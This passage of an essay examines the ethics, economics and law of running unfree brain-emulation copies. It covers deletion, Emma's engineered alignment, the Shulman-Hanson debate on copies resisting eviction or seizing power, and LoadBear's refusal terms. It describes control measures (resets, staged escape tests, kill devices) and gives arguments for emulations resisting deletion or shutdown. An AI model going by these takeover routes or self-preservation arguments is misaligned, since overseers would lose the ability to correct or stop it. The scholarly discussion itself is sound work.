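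Sharing the obligation doesn't determine which copy must do the work. The contract could avoid this problem by stating that every copy will work 100 hours. But the accountant can promise that only if every copy will be her, since nobody can promise another person's labour. If the copy is the woman who signed, it can change its mind and owe damages, as she could have. If it is someone else, it never promised anything. Either way, her signature may give the firm a claim to compensation, but it doesn't entitle the firm to force the copy to work.

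### Emma

The wrong discussed so far is forced labour, but an owner who controls copies in the ways already described does many other things to them. Bradley and Saad use an imaginary emulation called Emma to distinguish these. They are concerned with alignment, which means shaping an AI's goals to suit human beings, and the harm this could do to a system that matters morally.

A company called OpenMind builds Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, starting from averages of their brains, so she has no single original. At first she is barely coherent, and she reaches steady, human-like thought only after millions of years of simulated brain activity. The company then tests her values by tricking her into believing she has escaped and watching what she does. If she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. Whenever she has a thought the company doesn't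 want, it makes her anxious or afraid, until she stops having that thought. For office work, it starts her in a state where she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday. One stage of testing takes about ten million years of her time and just under two calendar years.

Bradley and Saad find ten wrongs in this treatment. The last column of the table describes what would remain of each wrong if Emma were content.

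| Wrong | What OpenMind does | If Emma is content |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Makes her for its own purposes, foreseeing the harm | Weaker for her, unchanged for the versions it discarded |
| Destruction | Deletes whole copies | Remains, if deletion is death and she hasn't agreed to it |
| Suffering | Uses fear, and stages betrayals and bereavements | Stops while she is content, but past suffering still counts |
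| Deception | Hides where she is and what is real | Remains |
| Brainwashing | Removes beliefs and goals it dislikes | Remains, and may be why she is content |
| Surveillance | Secretly watches her behaviour and thoughts | Remains |
| Exploitation | Sells her work without paying her | Remains while she has no real alternative |
| Confinement | Stops her from leaving | Weaker, but remains if it would still stop her |
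| Stunting | Holds back her abilities | Remains |
| Disenfranchisement | Denies her votes, property and contracts | Remains |

Contentment makes the most difference to suffering, which depends on how her life feels. Most of the other wrongs concern what she knows and what she is free to do. John Locke pointed out that a man who is happy to stay in a locked room still isn't free to leave. His contentment weakens the complaint, since he loses less than a man who is desperate to get out. People who think only experience matters would reject most of the wrongs in the table, and their main objection to OpenMind would be how it made her content.

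Bradley and Saad doubt that OpenMind could rely on Emma's consent instead. The company would be shaping her attitudes before she could agree to it. It couldn't inform her properly, because its tests work only if she doesn't know about them. They also think engineered consent to something harmful needs unusually strong evidence behind it, as consent does when someone offers a kidney to a stranger. Even sound consent might not last, because her mind changes so much along the way.

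The accountant is better off in one respect, since she had a mind of her own before the firm touched it and could agree in advance. She might even agree to some deception, as people do when they join a drug trial knowing they may get a placebo. But she would have to know roughly what kinds of deception to expect, and a copy that knew that much would be harder to fool.

Pay does not necessarily prevent exploitation. Bradley and Saad point out that OpenMind could put the market rate for Emma's work into an account in her name, but she would have no ready access to the money and would have had no chance to look for other work. They compare this with paying slaves or prisoners, which is better than not paying them but can still be exploitative.

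An owner might also argue that a rival would treat the copies worse. Bradley and Saad reply that if every firm reasons this way, the firms create the race that each uses as an excuse. OpenMind can at least claim to be protecting humanity from a dangerous machine, although Bradley and Saad answer that it created the danger itself. A firm that wants cheap bookkeeping can't make that claim.

Bradley and Saad don't claim that the list is complete, and they warn that Emma might suffer in ways no human can imagine. A copy of the accountant has a more ordinary mind, but it might learn that the firm has deleted four hundred others like it in one morning, which nobody has ever had to cope with.

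### Workers who want to serve

The disputed case so far involves a copy that refuses to work. An owner could avoid refusals by finding or making workers who want nothing more than to serve. Petersen's *The ethics of robot servitude* defends designing robots this way. Critics object that the same reasoning would allow someone to engineer human beings who were eager to serve. Petersen replies that few moral theories can easily explain why even that would be wrong, and that the existing explanations fail for robots. In later work he imagined a "Person-o-matic", a machine that makes an artificial person to any specification at the press of a button. The maker doesn't override anyone's wishes, because the person didn't exist before being made.

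That defence doesn't carry over easily to an emulation, which begins with a human being's wishes. If the firm edits the accountant's copy until the copy loves payroll, the firm is overriding someone who used to love other things. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2024) uses a similar case from Alfred Mele. Ann is a hard-working graduate student, and Beth is happy with a more relaxed life. The dean hypnotises Beth until her mind works like Ann's in the relevant respects. The two now want the same things, but most people would say that only Ann governs her own life. Bales concludes that autonomy depends partly on how people acquired their desires.

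Philosophers have given different explanations of what would be wrong with having servants, even ones who never wanted anything else. Maciej Musiał argued in 2017 that a being lacks full autonomy if someone deliberately selected its desires before it existed. Bales thinks this goes too far, since he doubts that he would be less autonomous if a god had designed him. He thinks a maker can respect a creature's autonomy by aiming at its flourishing and leaving it plenty of room to decide how to pursue that.

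Bartek Chomanski argues in *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019) that the makers show the vice of manipulativeness even if their servants are autonomous. On this view, we can condemn the project without showing that the servants lose anything. But because the argument is about the makers, it gives little guidance on what we would owe the servants once they existed.

To make his argument as hard as possible to defend, Bales imagines servants that are about as intelligent as people, enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral and could leave whenever they liked. They have wanted to serve from the moment they existed, and they want nothing else. He gives two reasons for thinking that their makers have still impaired their autonomy. One is the content of their desires. A servant that vacuums because somebody wants a clean room, and cooks because somebody wants dinner,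 has no aims independent of another person's. Bales compares it with a wife described by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see but, unlike the servant, still has some wishes of her own. Chomanski thinks the problem in her case is obsessiveness, while Bales thinks it is servility.

His other reason is that he thinks a servant's autonomy suffers if it has its desires because they suit its maker, whatever those desires are. All our desires have outside causes too, but nobody made us to use us as tools. Both reasons count against creating such servants, but he allows that other considerations could outweigh them.

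In Caplan's scenario, owners would search for a docile person and copy her instead of having to design someone. Bales's arguments work less well against this. Her desires came from her own upbringing, and she probably wants things besides work, such as seeing her sister and looking after her garden. If she understands the work and likes it, her agreement seems as good as anyone else's.

But the owner may have searched through a million people to find her. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent isn't a reliable safeguard when an unusually compliant individual can be copied into an enormous exploited underclass. If most people offered a job accept it, that is some evidence that the terms are reasonable, but acceptance by ten million copies of one exceptionally obliging woman shows only that the owner found someone who would accept. So the terms need some independent test, such as whether an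 ordinary person in her position would accept them. Bostrom and Shulman don't think it is generally wrong to design a mind with particular motives, but they want minds to be likely to approve of having been created. They would also avoid creating a mind that was likely to be miserable, even if it would approve, because its maker might have engineered the approval.

Some servants might want to die for their work. Bradley and Saad discuss an example from Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza called Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose deepest wish is to dive into the sun and send back what it finds. It knows that its makers gave it this wish, and it is delighted to have it. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if the mission were trivial enough, the probe would lack self-respect and making it would be wrong. Checking a payroll is more trivial than exploring the sun, so if deletion is death, a copy that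 died happily at six o'clock for the sake of a payroll would be a clear example of what they object to.

### Death or a forgotten afternoon

By five to six in the evening, a copy started at nine that morning has almost nine hours of memories that no other copy shares. After it is deleted, other copies will still have everything it remembered at nine. McKenzie and colleagues describe two views among people who accept that someone can survive as an emulation. Michael Cerullo and Keith Wiley hold that each copy immediately becomes a distinct person, so deleting it is a death. Kenneth Hayworth holds that identity consists mainly of memories, so creating and deleting copies may be permissible as long as the memories persist.

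Parfit had an experience that resembles the copy's. He had taken sleeping pills that let him stay awake for an hour but erased his memory of the second half. During that half-hour he could remember his past, but nobody would later remember what he was thinking. He didn't regard going to sleep as dying. If all that matters is having someone in the future who is psychologically close to you, the copy at five to six is in much the same position.

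But Parfit woke up with the same body and brain. Someone who thinks survival depends on those can say that he survived the night but that the copy does not survive deletion. The copy's replacement is also already running. If the copy asked to keep going, the owner could agree without taking anything from the replacement except hardware. It is hard to tell a worker who wants to go on living that she already does so as her replacement.

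Surveys show no consensus on whether an emulation of someone would be that person. McKenzie and colleagues asked 22 practitioners whether emulation would be a genuine revival. Thirteen mostly or fully expected it would, three leaned that way, one was unsure, and five leaned against or rejected it. In a separate survey of people interested in cryonics, about half felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. Professional philosophers are more doubtful, and about twice as many said emulation would be death as said it would be survival.

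We can't infer people's views on deletion from these figures, because the questions were all about whether a person survives by becoming an emulation. Someone can think a person does survive that way and still deny that a copy survives in other copies that lack its last few hours, as Cerullo does.

The answer also depends on how long ago the copy was made. If the owner deletes a copy one second after starting it, almost nothing is lost that its siblings don't have. After an afternoon, the loss is a few hours' thoughts and perhaps a new idea, and after a year it includes friendships, skills and changes of mind that no other copy has. After thirty years, the saved state the copy started from is a record of somebody much younger, so restarting it would be little comfort to the person about to be deleted. On Parfit's view, the loss grows gradually, with no moment when forgetting turns into death.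 On Cerullo's view, even the one-second copy dies, although one could still think it worse to kill a copy that had built a life of its own.

The length of a copy's life should be measured in the time the copy experiences, as the length of its pain should be. If an owner ran a copy for an hour at a thousand times human speed, the copy would experience about 1,000 hours, so the owner would be wrong to call it short-lived because it lasted an hour.

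The copy's own opinion matters too, and the owner has some influence over it. One of the people McKenzie and colleagues questioned said that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still be enthusiastic, while someone with philosophical reservations would be distressed to discover what they had become. An owner could scan only people who think of deletion as forgetting. Their copies would probably be calmer before deletion, and their agreement would be more convincing than that of someone who expected to die. But their belief might be false, and an owner who profits from it shouldn't be the one to decide whether it is true.

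A cautious owner could save copies instead of deleting them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the states of early digital minds so that somebody can compensate them later, when it is safe. Saved copies could be restarted, but at the roadmap's figure of 8,000 terabytes for a model of individual firing neurons, saving a thousand copies a day would take eight million terabytes of storage daily. An owner could save only what had changed since the morning, though nobody knows how much that would be. Saving a copy also does it no good unless somebody restarts it, and Bradley and Saad ask what would stop somebody from eventually destroying the backups.

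Even if deletion is only forgetting, the owner needs the copy's permission. An employer who drugged a human accountant every evening without her consent, so that she forgot the working day, would seriously wrong her, even though she would wake up healthy the next morning. Some people would probably agree to this for enough money. But if the accountant had agreed and then said, just before taking the drug, that she wanted to remember that day, the employer would have to let her.

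## Whether the arrangement would last

An owner who ignores all these objections still faces a threat to the arrangement from the firm's own progress. Copied workers go out of date, and the owner then wants their hardware for better workers. In the second of the guest posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, Shulman asks whether the old workers would let this happen.

### The Alices and the Bobs

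Shulman's example is a server farm at Google that runs millions of emulated programmers, all copied from one template, Alice, and specialised in the same programming language. Then a newer language replaces it, and another set of copies, the Bobs, who know the new language, do the same work for less. The Alices earn only enough to rent their hardware, so when demand for their skill falls they can no longer pay, and Google will evict them. Shulman calls this the genocide of a tightly knit group. He asks whether the Alices would comply, or would use politics, violence and any other means to get the capital they need to keep running.

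A small advantage is enough to cause an eviction. Suppose an Alice produces work worth $2.00 an hour and pays all of it in rent. A Bob who produces $2.10 can offer $2.05 for the same machine, and the landlord has no reason to refuse. Shulman expects this to happen repeatedly, at first because firms scan more productive people and later because they find better training methods. Most copies would expect to be evicted soon, so the Alices could look for allies among those who still had work.

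Shulman describes copies that pay for their own hardware. An owner of unfree copies pays for their hardware, but it has the same reason to switch to Bobs. Alices can lose something from this switch even if the owner already deletes them every evening. An Alice who accepts deletion because other Alices will carry on her life loses that consolation when the owner stops making them.

### Shulman's dilemma

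Hanson expects human investors to keep their wealth in such an economy, but Shulman thinks this expectation faces a dilemma. If the copies resist eviction, they will probably win, because they outnumber the investors and may control the weapons. If owners can make whole lineages of copies submit to deletion, somebody could use the same control to build a population of copies that seizes power. The result might be a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-making authority with no rival in the world.

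A firm can pause the Alices and overwrite them without their agreement, but it couldn't use copies to take over a country unless they wanted to succeed. They would have to plan, improvise and operate equipment where nobody could check every move. Being able to pause copies wouldn't give them that motivation, though loyal templates, thorough tests and frequent resets might. The dilemma is therefore more serious for Caplan's docile copies, who identify with their owners, than for accountants who would leave if they could.

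The accountants' owner depends on the pause button and the people who can press it. A manager with full access could take the copies over, sell them or set them free. If fifty people have access and each has a one in a thousand chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so within twenty years is about 63%. The owner will also eventually retire or die, and an heir who learns what the firm has been doing may not want to continue.

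### Hanson's ways of avoiding revolt

Hanson answered that people have accepted far worse than we imagine. In poor societies, people with an ordinary range of personalities have accepted mass slavery, the starvation of the poor, and the killing of old people who could no longer work. Few of those societies were totalitarian. He thinks wealth allows people to be horrified by this, and that emulations living at subsistence would come to see death more as the poor once did.

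Hanson also expected whoever lent copies their hardware to plan for when the copies became obsolete. Where copies weren't slaves, a lender might have to promise each one a retirement, perhaps endless life in a slow and cheap virtual world. If cost is roughly proportional to speed, as Hanson assumed, a copy that costs $2 an hour at human speed would cost about $17.50 a year at a thousandth of that speed, plus storage, and would experience less than nine hours in each calendar year. But he thought cultures that avoided such promises and still had few revolts would have a substantial competitive advantage.

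He listed six ways to avoid revolts without slavery. The table considers how each would work for an owner of hidden, unfree copies.

| Hanson's suggestion | For an owner of hidden, unfree copies |
|---|---|
| Build in devices that track and disable a copy's hardware | Easy, because the owner already controls the machines |
| Bring in better versions slowly, so that rebels can't agree on a date | The owner goes on running outdated workers in the meantime |
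| Keep copies that will become obsolete together on distant machines | Difficult for a firm with one data centre |
| Train copies of one person in several skills, so that some always have work | Useful, but the firm pays for more training |
| Choose people with no history of revolt, even in simulated revolts | The copies may recognise the simulation |
| Let other copies of the same person own the hardware and switch them off | Those copies would have to be free, and would know the secret |

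Shulman replied that he had considered such methods and agreed that they could work. He thought this proved his point, because Hanson's scenario depended on powerful means of control. Hanson answered that repossessing hardware and checking a worker's record are nowhere near enough to produce a totalitarian world government. Shulman said he had a detailed model of how one could arise but would need several posts to explain it, and the exchange ended with neither changing his mind.

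In a later reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that property rights, contracts and trade already provide most of the coordination that Shulman wanted from shared loyalty. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't produce enough, and more efficient farmers have often pushed them out. This is plausible as a description of free copies, but it gives an owner of unfree ones little reassurance. A farmer with a field and a family has something to lose by rebelling, while the accountant's copy owns nothing and can't enforce any promise the firm makes.

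### How often the poor attack the rich

Yudkowsky thought it historically unrealistic that emulations with ordinary human drives would tolerate being traded for longer than a week of human time. For an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, that week would last about nineteen years. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really couldn't imagine vast inequality without the poor immediately exterminating the rich.

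Shulman answered that most genocides of the previous hundred years had involved murdering an unusually prosperous minority and taking its property. That pattern fits the Armenians in the Ottoman Empire fairly well, but not the Roma under the Nazis or the Maya in Guatemala, who were poor. The killers also usually had the support of a government or an army. So the evidence supports a warning about copies who vote, fight and run the police, but it is much less relevant to copies shut in a data centre.

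Even a peaceful outcome could ruin the owners. Shulman pointed out that modern states routinely redistribute wealth. If emulations vastly outnumbered humans, dividing wealth equally could leave each human with less than they need to survive.

Hanson seems much less pessimistic about his own scenario than he is sometimes said to be. In October 2016 he debated Caplan at the Soho Forum on whether robots will eventually dominate the world. Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson had admitted to a 30% chance that emulations would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented under the post that he had meant to say "at most, not at least", and that he wasn't sure what he had actually said. His best guess could therefore be far below 30%. The figure is also for human extinction, so an owner couldn't use it to estimate how likely the copies in one building are to get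 out.

### Refusing to work except on stated terms

Copies can resist without violence by refusing to work. The fullest account of how they might organise this is a story by DataPacRat, *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*. In it, doctors freeze LoadBear's brain in 2028 and technicians scan it in 2037. By 2040 his copies have released his first saved state for anyone to download, because more backups make him less likely to disappear for good.

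Anyone may run a copy on certain terms. The copy must not owe an unreasonable debt for its running costs, and it must have either a fair chance of paying off the debt or its freedom. The user may not torture it. The copy must have uncensored contact with at least one of seven outside bodies, including the government of Canada and a network of other LoadBears. Resetting a copy counts as deleting it, so the user needs its prior consent. If the user breaks the terms, the copy considers itself free and will probably try to move to another server.

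LoadBear offers users several reasons to comply. A copy that can share in what it earns will work harder than one that hopes only to avoid punishment. A user who keeps a copy secret will eventually have to delete it, and may then face charges of kidnapping or murder. Honest use costs only about $1.60 for an hour's work. The copies also have a reason to keep the bargain, because strangers will go on running LoadBears only while LoadBears have a reputation for keeping their word.

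In the story, this doesn't always work. Besides the 2,387 copies known to be running, another 182 have stopped reporting in, and the others presume or know that somebody has paused or deleted those 182. Nobody can count the copies that never reported in.

### When an owner should believe the threat

Whether an owner who can reset LoadBear has reason to keep the terms depends on how likely the owner thinks he is to refuse. Suppose that keeping the terms earns the owner 30 an hour. Breaking them earns 40 if the copy gives in and loses 30 if the copy refuses, as in the earlier example of a forced copy. The owner then gains by breaking the terms only if the chance that the copy gives in is above 86%. If the copy refused even one time in five, an owner who had to decide once and for all would do better to keep the terms.

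An owner who can reset copies can keep trying new approaches until one works. If the owner tries a hundred approaches, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.6%. That chance rises to 37% if each approach has a 1% chance of success, and to 90% if each has a 0.1% chance. A commitment that would hold against almost any one attempt can therefore fail against an owner with enough patience and hardware to make many.

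The commitment must also be older than every saved state the owner holds, or the owner can go back to a copy that never made the commitment. LoadBear meets this condition for anyone who has only the published file. The accountant would have to make the commitment before she was scanned.

The copy must also prefer refusal when the time comes. This is LoadBear's weak point, because he wants most of all to survive. According to the document, a copy cut off from human contact will do any task it must to keep running. One isolated copy worked for thirty years of its own time before it looked for a way out, and the computer shut it down when it found one. A copy whose owner appears insane puts survival first and ranks its dignity low. An owner who read this would conclude that the threat was mostly bluff.

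A copy's refusal to work would be more convincing if it cared less about its own survival, or was due for deletion that evening anyway. The copy might also reason that nearly all copies from the same saved state, given the same demand, will decide as it does. If it gives in, thousands of others will have to work, and if it refuses, the owner may give up on the template. A copy that cared about the others would therefore have a strong reason to refuse, even if nobody outside ever heard about it.

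The copy must also know whether the owner has kept the terms, which is hard to check from inside the owner's computer. An owner could fake a reply from the Canadian government more easily than one from a sister. Real contact would expose the firm, so no owner can both honor LoadBear's terms and keep him secret.

An owner that couldn't break the commitment would copy someone who hadn't made it. The commitment therefore protects those who make it, perhaps even from being scanned, but it doesn't end the arrangement. A copy that gives in under threat can still do the work badly, which may be the most that a hidden worker can achieve.

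### Thieves, rivals and governments

Shulman's 2010 paper argues that the incentive to pirate emulations would exceed any in the software industry, because emulated labour would make up far more of a business's costs than any program does now. At the roadmap's figure of 8,000 terabytes, a template would fill about 270 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, so a thief would need a van or a very fast connection. Storage will get cheaper, though, and a firm with secret copies can't report the theft without revealing that it had them.

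A thief may also want the machines. Bostrom and Shulman point out that killing a country's human population destroys its production, whereas an attacker can take over the production of digital minds by replacing them and leaving the hardware intact. A criminal who broke into the accounting firm could delete its copies of the accountant and run others in their place. The owner would lose the business, but the deleted copies would be dead, and any copies made from a stolen template would have a new owner.

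Competition from honest rivals is a slower threat to the arrangement. By the earlier sums on forced labour, willing copies at subsistence pay undercut forced ones unless guarding is very cheap or threats raise output. In his summary of the dispute on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says Caplan expects competition to produce docile slaves wherever strong moral feeling doesn't prevent it. In that case, rivals would copy the arrangement instead of ending it. On Hanson's view, it would survive mainly where competition is weak.

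A government could also take over the firm, as Shulman expected. He thought a government was less likely to leave emulation in private hands than to let private citizens own nuclear missiles. Hanson answered that nuclear weapons are useful only for war, while emulation is like any technology that displaces competitors by lowering costs. Hanson's comparison suits a technology that spreads gradually and in public, but officials who suddenly discovered a secret workforce would have more reason to react as Shulman expected.

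Seizure by a state might not help the copies. Shulman notes that a state with an army and police of loyal copies, perhaps one for every other resident, could enforce a liberal constitution or create an appalling and permanent totalitarianism. A state that kept unfree copies would have no court above it and no need to make a profit, so it could probably keep the arrangement going longer than any firm.

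Even a state would face upheavals. Bostrom and Shulman warn that wars, revolutions and expropriations might come as often as they do now in the time emulations experience, and so much more often by the calendar. If a typical country had one upheaval a century, and a society of emulations living a thousand times faster had them a thousand times as often, that society would have about ten every calendar year. They conclude that people could be secure only under extremely stable institutions. An owner of unfree copies would need the same stability, but would have to achieve it without the law's help.

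### Replacing the copies with other software

An owner who wants accounts done has no particular need for a copied accountant to do them. Mark Bahner, a reader commenting on Econlib (2017), predicted that programs with human failings such as jealousy, greed and a need for sleep would always be extremely rare, because buyers would prefer programs without them. In an earlier Econlib comment, he recalled making this argument to Hanson, who insisted that an emulation must have these traits or it wouldn't be an emulation. Hanson's reply is true by definition, but it gives buyers no reason to choose an emulation.

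But Hanson also argued that nobody knows how to remove the failings and keep the skill. If he is right, emulations remain useful until somebody builds software that does the job without imitating a brain. The Alices wrote programs, which language models already do, so software that isn't a person might replace them.

Programs would probably replace unfree copies before free ones. In the first example of forced labour, a full hour's work cost about 43 from a forced copy, while a free copy might do it for 11. A program that did the work for 40 would replace the forced copies but not the free ones. It also wouldn't want to leave or tell anyone what the firm was doing.

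Replacement could also happen gradually. The owner might remove the accountant's homesickness one year and her curiosity the next, keeping each change that raised output. An owner worried about the law would also have reason to prefer a worker too altered for anyone to call it a person. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, mentions that digital workers might be much like slaves and that selection might favour those who like it. Shulman fears that enough competition of this kind could produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would consider worthless.

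In each of these cases, the arrangement ends because the owner no longer needs the copies. The owner then deletes them or leaves them in storage rather than freeing them.

### Whether anti-slavery law covers a copy

The 1926 Slavery Convention defines slavery as the status or condition of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". An owner who can buy, sell, lend, use and destroy a copy exercises all of these powers, more completely than any slaveholder did. So the legal question is whether a copy is a "person", which the convention doesn't define.

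The word "person" in the Slavery Convention can't cover everything with legal personality, because companies have that and owning shares in them isn't slavery. The French text, which is equally authoritative, uses *individu*, an individual. The meaning also can't depend only on each country's own law, because a government could then legalise slavery by declaring its slaves not to be persons, much as slave codes used to do. A lawyer for the copy would argue from this that the convention protects whoever is in fact an individual with a will of her own.

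The lawyer could also cite a 2009 ruling by the International Court of Justice, which held that when states use a general term in a treaty meant to last, they normally accept that its meaning may develop. But everyone who drafted the convention had human beings in mind, and no court has extended it further. Most judges would probably read "person" as "human being" until governments agreed otherwise. The convention also binds states rather than firms, so a firm would normally be bound only by a national law that implemented it.

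The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans slavery and involuntary servitude without specifying whom it protects, and it applies to private owners as well as governments. In 2012 a federal court in California dismissed a claim that SeaWorld was holding five orcas in slavery, ruling that the amendment protects only persons. Unlike an orca, an emulation could argue its own case in English, drawing on a human being's memories. That might persuade a judge, but the 2012 decision suggests that the argument would begin with whether an emulation counts as human.

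Hanson listed several forms that emulated labour might take: illegal copies, legal slaves, free minds renting their hardware, and minds that lenders could repossess for unpaid debts. He thought most of his economic conclusions would be the same in each case, but the law would distinguish between them. A 1956 supplement to the convention covers debt bondage, in which a debtor pledges personal services and either their reasonable value doesn't go towards the debt or their length and nature have no limit. Like the convention, the supplement protects only persons. LoadBear tries to avoid a similar arrangement by demanding a fair chance to pay off what he owes.

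### State laws against AI personhood

Some American states have already passed laws against treating artificial intelligence as a legal person. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would go further and declare AI systems non-sentient.

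None of these laws was written with brain emulations in mind. A copy's lawyer could argue that its intelligence is the accountant's own, not artificial, and that the copy is only asking the state to keep recognising her. The state could answer that she died in the scanner and that what remains is software on a machine. The Ohio bill would make the lawyer's first argument very difficult, because it defines AI broadly enough to cover software that simulates human thinking. In the other states a court would have to decide, and it might rely on the exclusion of inanimate objects instead.

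If the laws do apply, a copy in those states can't sue its owner, hold property or sign a contract in its own name. Hanson's free copies couldn't borrow money for hardware, and LoadBear's terms wouldn't form a binding contract with him. A sympathetic company or trust might hold the file and license it on his terms, but he would then depend on the company or the trustees.

A legislature could forbid anyone to inflict pain on an emulation, or to run one without a licence, and still refuse to call it a person. Dogs aren't persons, yet every American state punishes cruelty to them. The emulation would have to rely on a prosecutor to act for it, though, and the prosecutor would first have to learn of the crime. If federal courts decided that the Thirteenth Amendment protects emulations, that ruling would override conflicting state law.

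### Who owns a scan

The law protects an owner's claim to the file less well than the owner might expect. Common-law countries traditionally don't treat a corpse as property, but an Australian decision of 1908 made an exception for remains that someone has lawfully preserved with work and skill, so a laboratory might own the slices of a brain. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's highest court decided that a patient didn't own the cells his doctors had taken and turned into a valuable product, though he could sue because they had hidden their financial interest from him. The accountant's estate might have a similar complaint if the firm lied to her about the scan, or a claim for breach of contract if the firm went beyond what she had agreed to.

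American copyright protects original expression, which an emulation's data may lack. In 2008 a federal appeals court denied copyright to digital models of Toyota cars because they only reproduced the cars accurately. The more faithful an emulation is, the more it resembles those models. The firm might therefore have copyright in the program that runs the copy but not in the data copied from the accountant. It could treat the data as a trade secret, but to stop a thief from using the file, it would have to tell a court that the file existed.

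Privacy law has a gap too. The European Union's data protection regulation covers only living people. If the scan kills the accountant and the law doesn't count her copy as a person, a complete record of her mind isn't personal data under the regulation, and it is protected only if a member state has made its own rules about the dead. If a court did decide that the copy was a person, nobody could own it, though someone could still own the hardware it runs on.

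### Licensing copies and inspecting computers

Bostrom and Shulman propose that governments regulate the making of digital minds and what happens to them afterwards. Parents usually care about their children, but a firm that starts ten thousand copies may not care about them, so somebody else has to make sure they have good enough lives. Rapid copying would also strain other institutions. For example, a government couldn't guarantee everyone an income if anyone could create a million new claimants overnight.

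Besides encouraging hidden copies, minimum wages for emulations could put the places that set them at a disadvantage to places that didn't, as Hanson told Gizmodo. Shulman expects limits on copying to create the same disadvantage. If an emulation economy could double in size within weeks, a country without such rules could soon dominate neighbours that had them, so the neighbours might abandon their rules to keep up. Keeping the rules would then require a treaty, with inspectors to check compliance.

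Licences also affect only the firms that apply for them. To find the others, Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to monitor any hardware that could hold a digital mind, including private computers. They compare this monitoring to child protection. To limit the loss of privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that would have full access to a machine, report whether a crime is taking place, and then discard its memories of the visit. Its code could be public, so everyone could check what it did.

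Inspectors could find hidden workforces without checking every data centre at once. If each data centre has a 1% chance of inspection each month, and inspectors never miss a hidden workforce, an owner has a 55% chance of keeping one hidden there for five years. If the monthly chance of inspection is 5%, the owner's chance falls below 5%. But as copies come to need less computing power, they could run on ordinary computers, which are far more numerous than data centres. If an inspector's time costs $2 an hour, spending an hour on each of a billion computers every month would cost $24 billion a year.

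Mistakes would be a bigger problem than money. If one machine in a million held an unfree copy and inspectors wrongly accused one innocent owner in a thousand, then in a billion visits they would find a thousand real cases and make about a million false accusations. Each accusation would need a second check, probably by someone who kept their memories. An owner might also use encryption to defeat the inspector. A program can run while its data stay encrypted, but this slows computing so much that nobody could yet run an emulation that way at a profit. Bostrom and Shulman accept that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

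If the inspector is an emulation, each visit creates a mind and then erases what that mind has learned, so the inspectorate would need the same kind of consent from its inspectors that it required employers to get from their workers. A government that can look inside every computer can look for dissidents as easily as for slaves. Publishing the inspector's code would show what it was meant to report, but people would still need to know that the government was running only that code.

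Finding the copies also doesn't free them unless somebody pays for their hardware. Running ten thousand rescued accountants continuously at $2 an hour each would cost $175 million a year. At a thousandth of human speed, they would cost about $175,000 a year plus storage. In the LoadBear story, rescuers put damaged copies into slow, safe surroundings while they look for a cure. Healthy copies, though, would want to live at a normal speed and see their families. They would have to earn their running costs in competition with every other copy of an accountant, and if a better template appeared, they would be in the same position as the Alices.
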